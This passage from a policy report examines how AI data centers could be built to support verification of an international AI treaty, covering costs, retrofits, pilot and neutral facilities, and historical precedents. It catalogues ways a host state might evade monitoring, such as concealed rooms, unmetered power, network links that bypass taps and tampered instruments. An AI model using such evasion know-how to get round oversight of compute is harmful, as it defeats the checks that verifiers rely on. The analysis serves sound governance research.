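A fixed standard could even lock in a check that hosts know how to beat. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a scheme from OPAQUE, a security company, that keeps a model encrypted until the receiving machines prove that they meet the owner's conditions. The proof depends on signatures made with secret keys inside the chips. If an attacker has extracted a key, the signature still looks valid. Researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind. If a treaty's building rules required this method, removing it might take years.

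### Reasons to stay in an agreement

Friedman's political objection would apply even if all the equipment worked. He argues that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken a rule, but cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. Friedman notes that Plan A puts its own chances at only 3 to 15 percent. Plan A also puts the risk that the agreement would fail or be badly weakened in its first decade at about 48 percent.

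War on the Rocks adds that a country that expects its AI lead to bring lasting dominance would have no incentive to join, because monitoring would warn its rival. Better network taps would not change that, but they could help if both countries wanted a deal and each mainly feared that the other would cheat.

Visible preparation might also invite obligations the owner does not want. Once a company has fitted its halls with camera mounts and sealed cabinets, a regulator can require it to use them at little extra cost. This is not known to have happened at a data center, but voluntary security guidance has become mandatory in a similar way. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, notes that voluntary publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, have become requirements for federal contractors. American negotiators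 might also want something in return for access to data centers, which would be harder to get if American companies had already prepared for inspectors and Chinese companies had not.

Friedman calls verification research a sensible investment and would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and reversible concessions.

### Which features depend on the rules

Fist, Khan and colleagues propose five tests for policies that make sense under uncertainty in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The most useful test for a building is that a measure should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely. The table is a rough attempt to apply that test to the example site's features.

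| Feature | If a treaty only counts chips | If a treaty limits training | If there is no treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few entrances | Fewer places to check deliveries | Fewer places to check for storage drives | Fewer doors to guard |
| Separate power feed for each hall | Helps reveal hidden chips | Allows the host to cut power to one hall | Makes faults easier to isolate |
| Spare conduit | Carries camera cables | Carries cables for taps | Carries the owner's later upgrades |
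| Accurate drawings and photographs | Help inspectors find hidden rooms | Help inspectors trace network cables | Help with repairs and a future sale |
| Shielded evidence room | Little use | Useful if analysis happens on site | An expensive storeroom |
| Taps for one type of network link | Little use | Useful until the owner replaces the network | Little use |
| Permanently slow links between racks | Little use | Useful if the site may only answer users' questions | Prevents the owner from training large models |

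The first four features are worth having under almost any rule, though separate feeds cost more than good drawings. The last three depend on a particular rule or scheme, and slow links could seriously harm the owner's business.

### Provisions without equipment

Supporters of early design reply that a builder can include provisions for verification equipment, such as spare ducts, and install the equipment later, as the IAEA suggests for nuclear plants. This addresses much of the worry about locking in the wrong equipment and limits the political risk, since building in spare ducts does not oblige the owner to admit an inspector.

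The reply works less well for large provisions, because the builder still has to guess their size. A room with 100 kW of power reserved for the three racks in Cankaya's scheme could not run three of Nvidia's newest racks, which would need about 600 kW and liquid cooling. Nuclear designers had the same trouble at complex plants, where the safeguards approach often changed until shortly before start-up. Safer provisions are those that would still be useful if the guess is wrong, such as a wide duct or free wall space beside the electrical room. Whether to go further depends partly on how likely the owner thinks a treaty is.

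Waiting to build is also different from waiting to do research. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who writes as a non-expert, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, because the verification tools are not ready. With better tools, operators could turn them back on. If everyone waits for the rules, those tools may never arrive, since governments cannot write precise rules until they know what inspectors can check. A working test facility would give governments some evidence of this.

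### A pilot verifiable data center

Recommendation 10 of the Institute for Progress report is to build a pilot data center whose work others could verify. AI companies, cloud companies and nonprofits would build it through a proposed AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

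Researchers would first practice on smaller equipment. In one proposed competition, each team would receive a cluster of less than 1 MW, enough for almost 1,000 H100s, and make mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Some prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, and others to teams that proved a rival had cheated. The pilot would then test whether the surviving methods work together in one building, on the kind of work that leading AI companies do, at a reasonable cost. Intelligence agencies would look for ways to evade the checks. The Institute expects to need a series of pilots before it has a complete prototype.

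Success would show that the engineering works, but it might not persuade China, since American agencies would have helped design and test the system. The Institute separately recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that informal checks outside a treaty could build confidence and develop into a formal agreement. It also warns that verified claims about one data center reveal nothing about unverified work elsewhere.

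### A neutral data center

Harack and colleagues propose a *neutral mutually verified data center*. Like Cankaya's evidence room, it would mainly examine evidence from other sites, but it would preferably be in a country that is not closely aligned with either side. The host would send its data there encrypted. The computers would check the data against codes recorded earlier at the host's site, run the verifier's tests, and then delete the data.

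The two sides would build, maintain and guard the facility together, with a third state or an international body in charge. In normal operation, nothing would go in or out unless both sides agreed. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory in an emergency, because the host country could always seize the facility.

A larger version could also train and run AI models. The evidence would then never have to leave the building, and a state that quit the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed there. That risk partly answers Friedman, because it gives the state a reason to stay. But he objects to a similar feature of Plan A, which would put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. He warns that governments might rush to seize or destroy such valuable facilities in a crisis.

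Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that construction of such a data center could plausibly start immediately. They said that the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that letting both sides verify the building would make these problems harder to solve. Building one would therefore be partly an experiment in whether two rivals can trust the same computers. An existing building might suffice, but checking all of it could use up much of the saving.

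There is no known announcement that work on either facility has begun. The American pilot looks easier to start because it needs at most one government to take part, while the neutral data center needs two rival governments and probably a third country.

### Who would pay

Philanthropists can pay for prototypes. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them. But the Institute for Progress says a single rack-scale AI system can cost over $3 million, so $10 million would buy about three. An earlier Institute for Progress report on building AI infrastructure in the United States put the capital cost of an H100 data center at about $45,000 per chip, so a 1 MW cluster of 1,000 chips would cost about $45 million.

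The Institute expects companies to donate some hardware, but thinks the technology is too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone. It wants the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to fund complete prototypes. It cites Project Vela as the precedent, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban.

Aarne argues that verifiability also has commercial value. He defines it as the ability of a data center's operator or user to make claims about the site that outsiders can check. An AI company could prove to a regulator that it was meeting security requirements from moment to moment, or show a customer which code had handled their data. He also thinks verifiability would make it safer to deploy AI abroad. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* adds that governments could allow more chip exports if they had reliable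 guarantees about how buyers would use the chips.

Companies already sell parts of this. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that releases a model's decryption key only after the machine proves that nobody has altered its software. OPAQUE (2026) announced a common format, developed with hardware companies including AMD and Intel, for recording what an AI system ran and which rules it followed. These are sales claims, so they are better evidence that companies expect demand than that customers will pay.

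A customer also needs less than a treaty verifier, because the customer wants proof that its own job ran correctly, while the verifier needs to know that no other job ran. Harack and colleagues point out that proving a computation happened does not prove that nothing else did. NVIDIA's design also does not cover network and storage security outside the protected part of the hardware. Commercial demand might therefore help pay for checks on declared work, but governments or philanthropists would probably have to fund the measures against undeclared work.

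Lawmakers would need the precise standards that Aarne finds missing before they could require verifiability. A treaty standard would also need tests on the equipment actually installed in the data hall. For example, software can pass all 91 checks in the public test suite for OPAQUE's model-encryption standard without any cryptographic test of the AI chip.

### Overlap with security standards

New security standards already call for some of what a verifier would want. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes a specification from the European standards body ETSI that calls for logs that resist alteration or deletion and verifiable records of how a developer trained a model. An auditor could use both, although a treaty would need extra safeguards because the host might falsify them. NIST has also published a draft on AI data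 center security that covers access, management, computation and storage.

The most secure data centers would have much in common with verifiable ones. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites that run finished models and protect them from the most capable foreign intelligence services. These sites would have strictly separated parts, limited outside connections, and one-way data links, all of which would make a verifier's work easier.

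But they would also restrict physical access, and would exclude a foreign inspector carrying electronics. Mondaq notes that US agencies are banning certain foreign-made equipment used in data centers, so a tap built in China might be illegal. A designer could reduce the conflict by putting the verifier's cabinets outside the protected area and sending data to them over a one-way link. RAND says proven technology is enough to build its secure sites today. That sounds more optimistic than Harack and colleagues, but RAND's design only has to keep adversaries out, not admit two rivals as a neutral data center would.

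### Permits, public land and contracts

Governments could offer builders incentives to include verification features. The Institute for Progress's infrastructure report proposed special zones where companies would get faster permits and help financing power plants in exchange for security commitments. It argued that a company that pays for strong security while its rivals do not will fall behind, so the government should make the investment worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to verification. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an order that made federal land available for AI data centers and set some initial security requirements.

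Leasing out public land gives the government a simple way to set terms for data centers. The Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) reports that officials broke ground in March on a 10-gigawatt AI data center in Ohio, a hundred times the size of the example site. ConstructConnect, a construction news service, says the project is partly on federal land around a former uranium-enrichment plant and should open in phases from 2028. A lease for a site like this could require the builder to photograph every trench before filling it, keep accurate drawings and give each hall its own power feed. The later phases may still be early enough in design for such terms to add little cost.

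The government could use its contracts to influence companies that build on private land. According to Mondaq, NIST's recommendations, once final, may enter procurement terms as earlier ones did. If NIST added construction records to its recommendations, a company that wanted to sell AI services to the government would have a reason to keep those records.

Such conditions have drawbacks. Slow or demanding permits could send projects abroad, since some states and towns have already paused data center construction and Gulf countries are offering AI companies cheap power. A lease that named a particular meter or tap would again risk locking in the wrong equipment. American leases and contracts also would not prepare data centers in China, where Beijing would have to set its own conditions.

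## What early design costs and what it saves

Whether a lease or contract should require such features depends partly on their cost. No known study compares the cost of designing an AI data center for verification with that of retrofitting one later, and the nuclear literature doesn't measure the saving from early design either. Published prices for buildings, servers and computing time still allow a rough comparison, with guesses for the other costs.

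### The price of a data center

Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that a large AI data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The racks in the example site's ten halls use 80 MW. If they all held AI servers, the site would cost about $3.5 billion, of which $2.4 billion would be for computing hardware and $1.1 billion for land, construction, power and cooling.

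*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) gives a finer breakdown for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The rack costs about $3 million, and its share of the data center costs another $1.5 million. That second figure includes $530,000 for electrical systems and $240,000 for the building, which is about 5 percent of the $4.5 million total. In the same proportions, the example site's building would cost roughly $190 million and its electrical systems roughly $400 million.

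Most published construction prices are for ordinary cloud data centers. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) lists 2025 construction prices from $6.7 million per MW in Spain to $8.5 million in the United Kingdom. Owner-supplied equipment adds $3.5 million to $3.8 million per MW in Europe. These figures exclude substations, fiber connections and the tenant's fittings. Turner & Townsend's *AI data centre rush raises alarm over construction supply chain* reports that AI data centers in the United States cost 7 to 10 percent more to build than traditional ones of similar capacity. The consultancy's *Data centre construction cost trends* says that extensive global figures for AI sites are not yet available.

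Construction costs also vary widely between countries. *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction* (Ngo, 2025) reports $14.53 per watt in Singapore and $6.12 in Shanghai, the cheapest city it mentions. Extra walls and ducts might therefore cost much less in China than in the United States.

None of these sources gives a separate price for submeters or monitoring cables, which are the items a designer would most want to price.

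### Preparing a new building

The table gives invented costs for the example site. The left side shows what the owner would spend on provisions during construction. The right side shows the extra work a retrofit would need if the owner had left them out.

| Provisions in a new building | $ million | Extra work in a retrofit | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design work and construction records | 0.5 | Surveys and tests | 3 |
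| Floor space | 1 | New cables and walls | 12 |
| Extra walls and doors | 1.5 | Moving equipment | 5 |
| Meter fittings, conduit and mounts | 2 | Shutdowns | 20 |
| **Total** | **5** | **Total** | **40** |

The provisions would add about 0.14 percent to the cost of the site. The design work would take five engineers six months, at $200,000 a year each. The meter fittings, conduit and mounts would add 0.5 percent to the cost of the electrical systems.

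Floor space is fairly cheap. The ten halls cover about 20,000 square meters, so even attributing the building's entire cost to them gives about $9,500 per square meter. At that rate, a 100-square-meter room for examining evidence would cost a little under $1 million.

Reserving power for the evidence room would be much more expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, values an illustrative 100 MW site in the United States at roughly $10 billion over its life. If the value is proportional to the power available for computing, leaving 100 kW unused would cost about $10 million, twice as much as all the provisions in the table. The owner would do better to install the room's cables and use the power elsewhere until a verifier needed it.

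The total also depends on spare generators, which the table assumes all the halls share. At an invented price of $2 million per generator, separating the monitored halls from the closed ones would take two extra generators and add $4 million. Giving every hall its own generator group would take 18 extra and add $36 million.

### Late openings

The largest potential cost of early design is a delayed opening. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost the owner of their 100 MW site over $500 million, or about $42 million a month if the loss built up evenly.

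Most of this loss comes from receiving money later. The model discounts future income by about 6 percent a year, so $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $9.4 billion today. This simple calculation gives a loss of nearly $570 million, close to the full model's $543 million. A company that builds its own AI models would also fall behind its rivals.

In the model, a three-month delay costs $178 million and a six-month delay costs $353 million, or about $59 million a month in both cases. The monthly rate is lower for a full-year delay because the model records spending by whole years, and a longer delay can push the purchase of billions of dollars' worth of chips into the next year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call this an artifact of the model and describe their conclusions as tentative.

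At these rates, each week of delay would cost between $10 million and $14 million. Waiting one week for inspectors would therefore cost at least twice as much as the provisions. Three or four weeks would offset the $40 million the provisions might save later.

An inspection can hold up some of the builders without delaying the opening. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site takes about 30 months to start operating if it waits for a grid connection, and 18 months if it generates its own power at first. If the grid connection determines the opening date, a two-day trench inspection early in construction might cost little more than the builders' wages. The same two days just before the opening could cost $3 million to $4 million.

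Suppose inspectors hold up each of a site's ten halls three times, for two days each time: before the builders pour the floor, before they close the walls and after they finish. If several teams inspect all the halls at once and every stop delays the opening, the site loses six days, at a cost of $8 million to $12 million. If one team has to inspect the halls in turn and the site cannot open until the team has finished, the delay could reach 60 days and cost more than $80 million.

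Bjornard and colleagues advise the project team at a nuclear plant to coordinate IAEA visits so that they interfere as little as possible with construction. A data center would need stricter arrangements because each day is worth so much. The verifier could keep inspectors near the site, and the two sides could agree on how long builders must wait for an inspector before photographing the work and carrying on. That would protect the owner's schedule, but the verifier would have weaker evidence about any work its inspectors didn't see.

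### Shutdowns and other retrofit costs

A shutdown at a working data center costs more than an equally long delay in opening one. The site in the Carnegie model earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A month's shutdown would lose almost all of that, since the electricity it saves costs less than 5 percent of revenue under the model's main assumptions. When a site opens late, the owner still receives most of the income, but later, and can often postpone buying the chips. During a shutdown, the owner has already paid for the chips, and they are losing value.

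At that rate, shutting down the whole site would cost about $6.7 million a day, and shutting down one hall about $670,000. If electricians needed three days in each of the ten halls to disconnect the main cables and fit solid current rings, the lost income would be $20 million, half the extra cost of the retrofit in the table. The loss could be greater if one training run used all eight monitored halls, because closing any of them might interrupt the whole run.

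Work on individual racks is much cheaper. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, two large cloud companies charged about $18,000 a day for a rack of 72 chips in October 2025. Disconnecting one for two hours to fit a meter would cost about $1,500 in lost rent. Most of the expense of a shutdown comes from work on the cables that supply a whole hall, so a builder with a small budget should prepare those cables first.

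The owner can also reduce the loss by choosing when to do the work. The Carnegie model assumes that the owner replaces the chips every four years, and the site's monthly revenue could fall into the tens of millions of dollars before then. If electricians fitted the meters while technicians replaced the servers, the extra shutdown might cost very little. A treaty that required monitoring within three months would remove that option at most sites.

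The other retrofit costs are harder to estimate. ASHRAE's *Retrofit modernization strategies*, from an engineering society, recommends running computer simulations of equipment failures and power surges before changing a working data center. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says replacing doors and access controls requires a careful survey and is often harder than building from scratch. The property news site Bisnow reports that experts find new construction simpler and less risky for existing computers. But Data Centre Review's *Is retrofit now the fastest route to AI capacity?* (2026) says a retrofit can open much sooner than a new building, despite the cost of modernizing its power and cooling.

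This advice concerns upgrades for AI servers or ordinary security, so it gives little idea of what treaty monitoring would cost. Replacing a cooling system is a much larger job than adding a meter. Some equipment might cost little more to retrofit than to install early. For example, Baker and colleagues note that security cameras are already standard in data centers.

A poor layout can also raise running costs for years. One of KPMG's interviewees said keeping one person on shift throughout the year takes four employees. If each employee cost $80,000 a year, an invented figure, one permanent guard post would cost $320,000 a year, or $3.8 million over the 12 years in the Carnegie model. A layout that needed two fewer posts would save more than the $5 million cost of the provisions. Even without a treaty, the owner would get some of that saving if it would otherwise have guarded the extra doors.

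### The cost of the monitoring equipment

Buildings prepared for verification would use much the same meters, taps and computers as unprepared ones, so the price of this equipment has little effect on whether early design saves money. The price could still affect whether the host accepts monitoring.

At Epoch AI's prices, the hardware in the eight monitored halls would cost about $1.9 billion. Cankaya's ceiling of 10 percent of that cost would be about $190 million, and the ideal ceiling of 1 percent would be about $19 million. These ceilings are targets for winning political and commercial acceptance, and Cankaya does not claim that the system can meet them.

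Some evidence exists on the cost of individual components. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests that developing a demonstration version of its gateway would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway's parts would cost less than the engineers' time, and storing the recorded traffic would add negligibly to the cost of a data center. These estimates do not cover guards, inspectors, shielding or the computers in the evidence room.

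### When provisions pay for themselves

Suppose the provisions cost *E* today. Monitoring would later cost *I* to install in a prepared building and *R* in an unprepared one. The chance that the owner will have to install it is *p*.

An owner who prepares the building pays *E* whatever happens, and also has a chance *p* of paying *I*. The average cost is therefore *E* + *p* × *I*. For an owner who does not prepare, it is *p* × *R*. Preparing is cheaper on average when *E* + *p* × *I* is less than *p* × *R*, which is the same as:

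*E* < *p* × (*R* − *I*)

With invented costs of $5 million for *E*, $20 million for *I* and $60 million for *R*, a prepared building saves $40 million if the owner has to install monitoring. The provisions pay for themselves on average if the chance of that is above 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5 percent. The next table shows how much this threshold depends on the three costs.

| Assumption | *E* ($ million) | *I* ($ million) | *R* ($ million) | Chance needed to break even |
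|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 20 | 60 | 12.5% |
| Retrofit needs no extra shutdown | 5 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| Owner buys two extra generators | 9 | 20 | 60 | 22.5% |
| Inspections delay opening by one week | 15 | 20 | 60 | 37.5% |
| Inspections delay opening by one month | 47 | 20 | 60 | Never breaks even |
| Owner adds only the cheapest provisions | 1 | 40 | 60 | 5% |

The delay costs in the table use the lower estimate of about $42 million a month. At that rate, a one-month delay makes preparation more expensive than a retrofit, even if the owner is certain to need monitoring.

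The last row describes an owner who keeps good drawings and adds spare ducts and meter fittings but leaves everything else for later. This costs $1 million and saves $20 million in a retrofit, half as much as the full set of provisions. The cheaper option is better if the chance of needing monitoring is below 20 percent, and the full set is better above that. At a 10 percent chance, the cheaper option saves a net $1 million on average, while the full set loses $1 million.

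*p* should be lower than the chance of a treaty, because the treaty would also have to cover this building while it was still in use, and the building's provisions would have to suit the equipment the verifier wanted. If there were a 25 percent chance of a monitoring requirement and a 50 percent chance that the provisions suited it, *p* would be 12.5 percent, just enough to break even in the original example.

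A long wait also makes the provisions less valuable. At the Carnegie model's discount rate, a saving of $40 million in ten years is worth about $22 million today, which raises the break-even chance from 12.5 to about 22 percent. If the saving comes immediately but half of it goes to the verifier, the break-even chance is 25 percent for an owner that considers only its own $20 million.

Nobody has published a good estimate of *p*. Plan A puts its own chances at 3 to 15 percent, but that estimate is for one very ambitious agreement. A narrower treaty or a national law might also require monitoring, though either could exempt the building. An owner could reasonably estimate *p* at above or below 12.5 percent.

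The formula also counts only money. A government might pay for provisions that lose money on average if they let inspectors start work months earlier in a crisis.

Owners can apply the same test to each provision separately instead of accepting or rejecting them all together. If photographing the trenches costs $50,000 and could avoid a $1 million survey, it is worth doing when the chance of a treaty is above 5 percent. If shielding the evidence room during construction costs $3 million and would save only $2 million later, the owner should wait even if a treaty is certain.

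## Which forms of evasion early design makes harder

The cost comparison assumed that prepared and retrofitted buildings would end up equally well monitored. If a host could hide more in a retrofitted building, early design might be worthwhile even when it lost money.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten ways to detect prohibited data centers and training runs, and how a host might evade them. They hope that combining several imperfect methods would cover the gaps in each. The table lists six forms of evasion from the published proposals, with an assessment of how much better a verifier would do against each if it had watched the construction instead of arriving when the building was already running.

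| Form of evasion | What the verifier would notice | Does early access help? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed room | Space missing between the inside and outside measurements | A lot, until builders close the walls | Long nuclear practice, but no known trial at a data center |
| Unmetered supply | A cable that is not on the drawings, or more heat than the meters explain | A lot for buried cables | Physics and arithmetic |
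| Undisclosed network link | A duct or cable that bypasses the taps | Partly, because it does not help with radio or later additions | Published designs only |
| Chips moved or swapped | A serial number or key that does not match the record | Mainly for the first set of chips | Portals at missile factories, and sampling theory |
| Tampered monitors | Broken seals, or instruments that disagree | Unclear, because the host gains time too | Nuclear experience with authentication |
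| Undeclared site | Unusual cooling or power lines, chips missing from sales records, or a tip | No | Nuclear inspectors missed several |

The ratings are judgments. There is no publicly known test of these checks at a data center whose owner was trying to cheat.

Baker and colleagues rate construction checks lower than the table suggests. They list design information verification among 15 supplementary methods, which either cover too little to answer any of their main questions or can clearly be circumvented. Proving that hall 8 has no false wall doesn't show what its chips are computing, but other checks rely on the building being what it seems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* warns that network taps fail if data can get around them. Whether the taps cover all the wires depends partly on what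 is in the trenches and walls, which inspectors can check best while these are open.

Early access helps less with an unmetered electricity supply once the building is running. Inspectors can spot an extra cable in a trench during construction, but afterward they depend on meters and heat measurements, which would be much the same in either building. Wasil and colleagues think that coarse energy readings may catch only large violations, which fits the earlier calculation that a 1 percent metering error at the grid connection could hide about 1,000 chips.

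Early design gives only a temporary advantage in tracking chips. In a new building with a portal, inspectors can record every chip from the first delivery, while in an old building they have to start with whatever is in the racks. But if the owner replaces the chips every four years, as the Carnegie model assumes, both buildings will soon contain only chips that came in through a monitored door. Inspectors' knowledge of the foundations stays useful for much longer.

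People also have to design, build and wire a concealed room. Baker and colleagues point out that published lists of contributors to large AI models, such as the 287 names listed for GPT-4, probably omit construction and maintenance staff who could also report a violation. A verifier can speak to the electricians more easily during construction than ten years later, when it would first have to find them.

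### The trusted baseline

The main gain from early access is a *trusted baseline*, a record the verifier has checked itself of what the building contained on a known date. Later inspectors can look for changes from that record. Suppose inspectors photographed 40 ducts at the example site before the builders poured the floor. To add another duct later, the host would have to cut concrete or dig inside the fence, which is hard to do unnoticed on a site with cameras and a guarded gate. Without the photographs, inspectors who find 40 ducts cannot tell whether a 41st lies under the floor.

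A baseline scan also helps resolve innocent anomalies. If a wall is 20 centimeters thicker than in last year's scan, someone must have worked on it, and the host should be able to say who and why. Without an earlier scan, the verifier can't tell whether the wall was always that thick. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should first ask for an explanation, and only later demand intrusive checks or a temporary pause. A good baseline could allow more disputes to be resolved by explanation alone.

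The value of watching construction depends on how suspicious the verifier already is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a site has a concealed network link. A survey of the finished building would find an existing link 80 percent of the time, and watching the construction would find it 95 percent of the time. Finding nothing would lower the chance that a link exists to about 2 percent after a survey and about 0.6 percent after watching construction, and many governments could accept either level of risk.

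If the verifier starts with a 50 percent suspicion that there is a concealed link, a survey that finds nothing lowers it to 17 percent, while construction checks that find nothing lower it to about 5 percent. Early access therefore matters most between states that expect each other to cheat.

A baseline also goes out of date. If a company finishes a building in 2028 and a treaty begins in 2031, nobody will have watched the building for three years, and the host could have moved an inside wall and repainted it. Disturbing the foundations without leaving marks is much harder, so photographs of the trenches would keep most of their value.

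### Recovering a baseline at an existing site

A verifier that arrives late has to rebuild the baseline, where possible from evidence the host did not control. It could ask the city for building permits, the electricity company for connection agreements, and the contractors for invoices. Old satellite images might show the site while the trenches were open. If the invoices include 12 kilometers of duct and the drawings account for only 11, the host needs to explain the extra kilometer.

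Inspectors would then measure the building inside and out and trace the cables they can reach. They could check the floors and walls with radar and by drilling test holes in places they choose. The host will want to limit the drilling because dust and vibration are bad for servers. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many holes to drill.

The most informative test may be for the host to shut down all the declared equipment in one hall while inspectors look for anything that still draws power, gives off heat or sends data. Shutdowns are expensive, so the best time for the test is during a server replacement, when the racks are already empty and the walls behind them are easier to see.

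Inspectors then count the chips. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report, they also examine the chips for tampering and audit the site's security. Once they have finished, the seals and cameras are installed, and the verifier has a baseline dated that day.

Some doubt will remain, and repeating the survey may not reduce it much. If a radar survey misses a duct one time in five by chance, two independent surveys would both miss it only one time in 25. But if steel in the floor blocks the signal, the second survey will miss the duct too, and only a different method, such as drilling, would help.

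Inspectors could also miss chips that were removed before they arrived. They might confirm that the example site holds the 80,000 chips it declares without learning that it held 90,000 a month earlier. They would need the manufacturers' sales records to find the other 10,000, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips already in existence. A new building does not help with this if the owner fills it with old chips.

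### What the host can prepare

A skeptic could reply that early design helps the host more than the verifier. The host chooses the architect and builders and orders the materials. If the plans show where every camera and meter will go, the host has a year or more to study their weak points before an inspector sees the site. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification, so it could afford to build a full-size copy of one hall to practice in. A quick retrofit of an existing site might catch the host unprepared, because it designed the building before it knew what equipment the verifier would bring.

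This is a good argument against publishing a finished sensor plan. It is a weaker argument against building in provisions for sensors, because the host cannot tell from a mounting point whether it will hold a camera. Suppose hall 8 has fixed cameras at its doors and 40 other mounts, and inspectors draw lots to decide which 15 of the 40 get a camera. If a host's plan depended on two particular mounts being empty, both would be empty in about 38 percent of draws. If the inspectors drew again every three months, both would stay empty for a whole year only about 2 percent of the time.

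Baker and colleagues see the same tension in the design of the instruments. If the designs are open, both sides can examine them and outside experts can look for faults, but the host can also look for ways to fool the instruments. They suggest that it may be best to let everyone vet some details and keep others confidential. The host is unlikely to accept secret devices near its servers, but it might accept secrecy about which of several approved devices goes where.

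The surprise of a retrofit also doesn't last, because the host would have to help install the cameras and would see them once they are up. But the host can put something into the structure itself only during construction.

### The embassy in Moscow

American diplomats learned this in the 1980s. In 1979 a Soviet contractor began building a new office block for the US embassy in Moscow, under an agreement between the two governments. The contractor made many of the concrete parts off-site, where no Americans were watching. American officials expected they could find any listening devices afterward and remove or disable them.

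In 1985 the United States stopped construction after discovering devices built into the structure. Specialists examined the shell but could not be confident they had found everything, and Washington argued for years over whether to tear it down. Eventually American workers removed the top two floors and built four new ones with materials from the United States. The building opened in 2000, 21 years after construction began.

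The comparison with the Moscow building is not exact, because the host of a data center would be building for itself. It fits best in the evidence room, where the verifier's computers would sit inside walls the host had built. It also gives some idea of how hard it is to clear a finished building. The Americans could cut into the Moscow shell wherever they liked and had no servers to protect, yet they still ended up replacing the most important part. Inspectors at a working data center would have far less freedom.

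Several controls during construction make it harder for the host to tamper with building parts. Builders can cast the concrete on site in front of inspectors, or the verifier can post someone at the factory. The host can also order more parts than it needs and let the verifier choose which to install and which to break open. If the host has tampered with three of 60 wall panels and inspectors break open 20 at random, they have about a 71 percent chance of finding at least one of the three. The remaining 40 need seals or a camera until they are in the wall, so that the host can't swap them.

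The safest course for the evidence room is the one the Americans ended up with: trusting the builder with as little as possible. The host would provide a bare space, and the two sides would fit it out later with materials they had both checked. This is another reason to reserve the room early but leave it unfinished. The host needs protection too, because a panel the verifier brought in could also contain a listening device.

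Baker and colleagues would take similar care with monitoring devices. Both sides would use the same simple design, and the host would oversee manufacture and assembly. These precautions work equally well in an old building. Early design helps mainly by keeping the cables and cabinets where inspectors can see them.

### When the host has to declare the building

Construction controls are possible only if the verifier knows about the building in time. The IAEA's original deadline for design information, 180 days before nuclear material first arrived at a plant, was too late for that. In 1992, after inspectors learned that Iraq had built secret nuclear facilities alongside its declared ones, the IAEA's board replaced that deadline with the current duty to give notice once the decision to build is made.

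Iran accepted the new rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it would return to the old one. In September 2009 it told the IAEA that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Days later the American, French and British leaders announced that their intelligence agencies already knew about it. Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the new rule and that it had given notice earlier than it needed to, since there was no nuclear material on site. The IAEA replied that a state could not drop the rule on its own and that Iran should have declared the plant when it decided to build it.

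Inspectors visited that October. They found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, with construction well advanced but no centrifuges installed. They could compare the tunnels and halls with Iran's drawings, but they had not seen the earlier construction and had trouble establishing when it had started. Iran said it had decided in 2007 to build the plant, but satellite images showed construction at the site several years earlier. The late declaration made the IAEA less confident that Iran had no other undeclared plants.

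The same timing problem would be worse at a data center, because construction is much faster. Suppose a site takes 18 months to build. The builders fill the trenches by month 4 and close the walls by month 10, and the first chips arrive in month 15. If the owner had to give notice 180 days before the chips arrived, inspectors would learn about the site in month 9. The trenches would already be filled, and inspectors would have a month to see the walls that were still open. If the owner had to give notice when it applied for a permit or a grid connection, inspectors could see the trenches and all the walls before they were closed.

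*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require owners of large chip clusters to declare them to their national authorities. This duty would begin only once someone owns the chips, which is even later than under the IAEA's old rule, so the treaty would need a separate duty to declare buildings.

An owner could plan an ordinary cloud hall and later fill it with AI chips. A simple solution would be to make owners declare every new data center above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. A list of that length seems manageable. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW would raise the count to between 10,000 and 30,000.

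An early declaration rule also makes it easier to punish a host for failing to declare a data center. If a satellite finds a large undeclared data center under construction, the host has already broken the rule and cannot claim, as Iran did, that it planned to declare the site later.

### Undeclared sites

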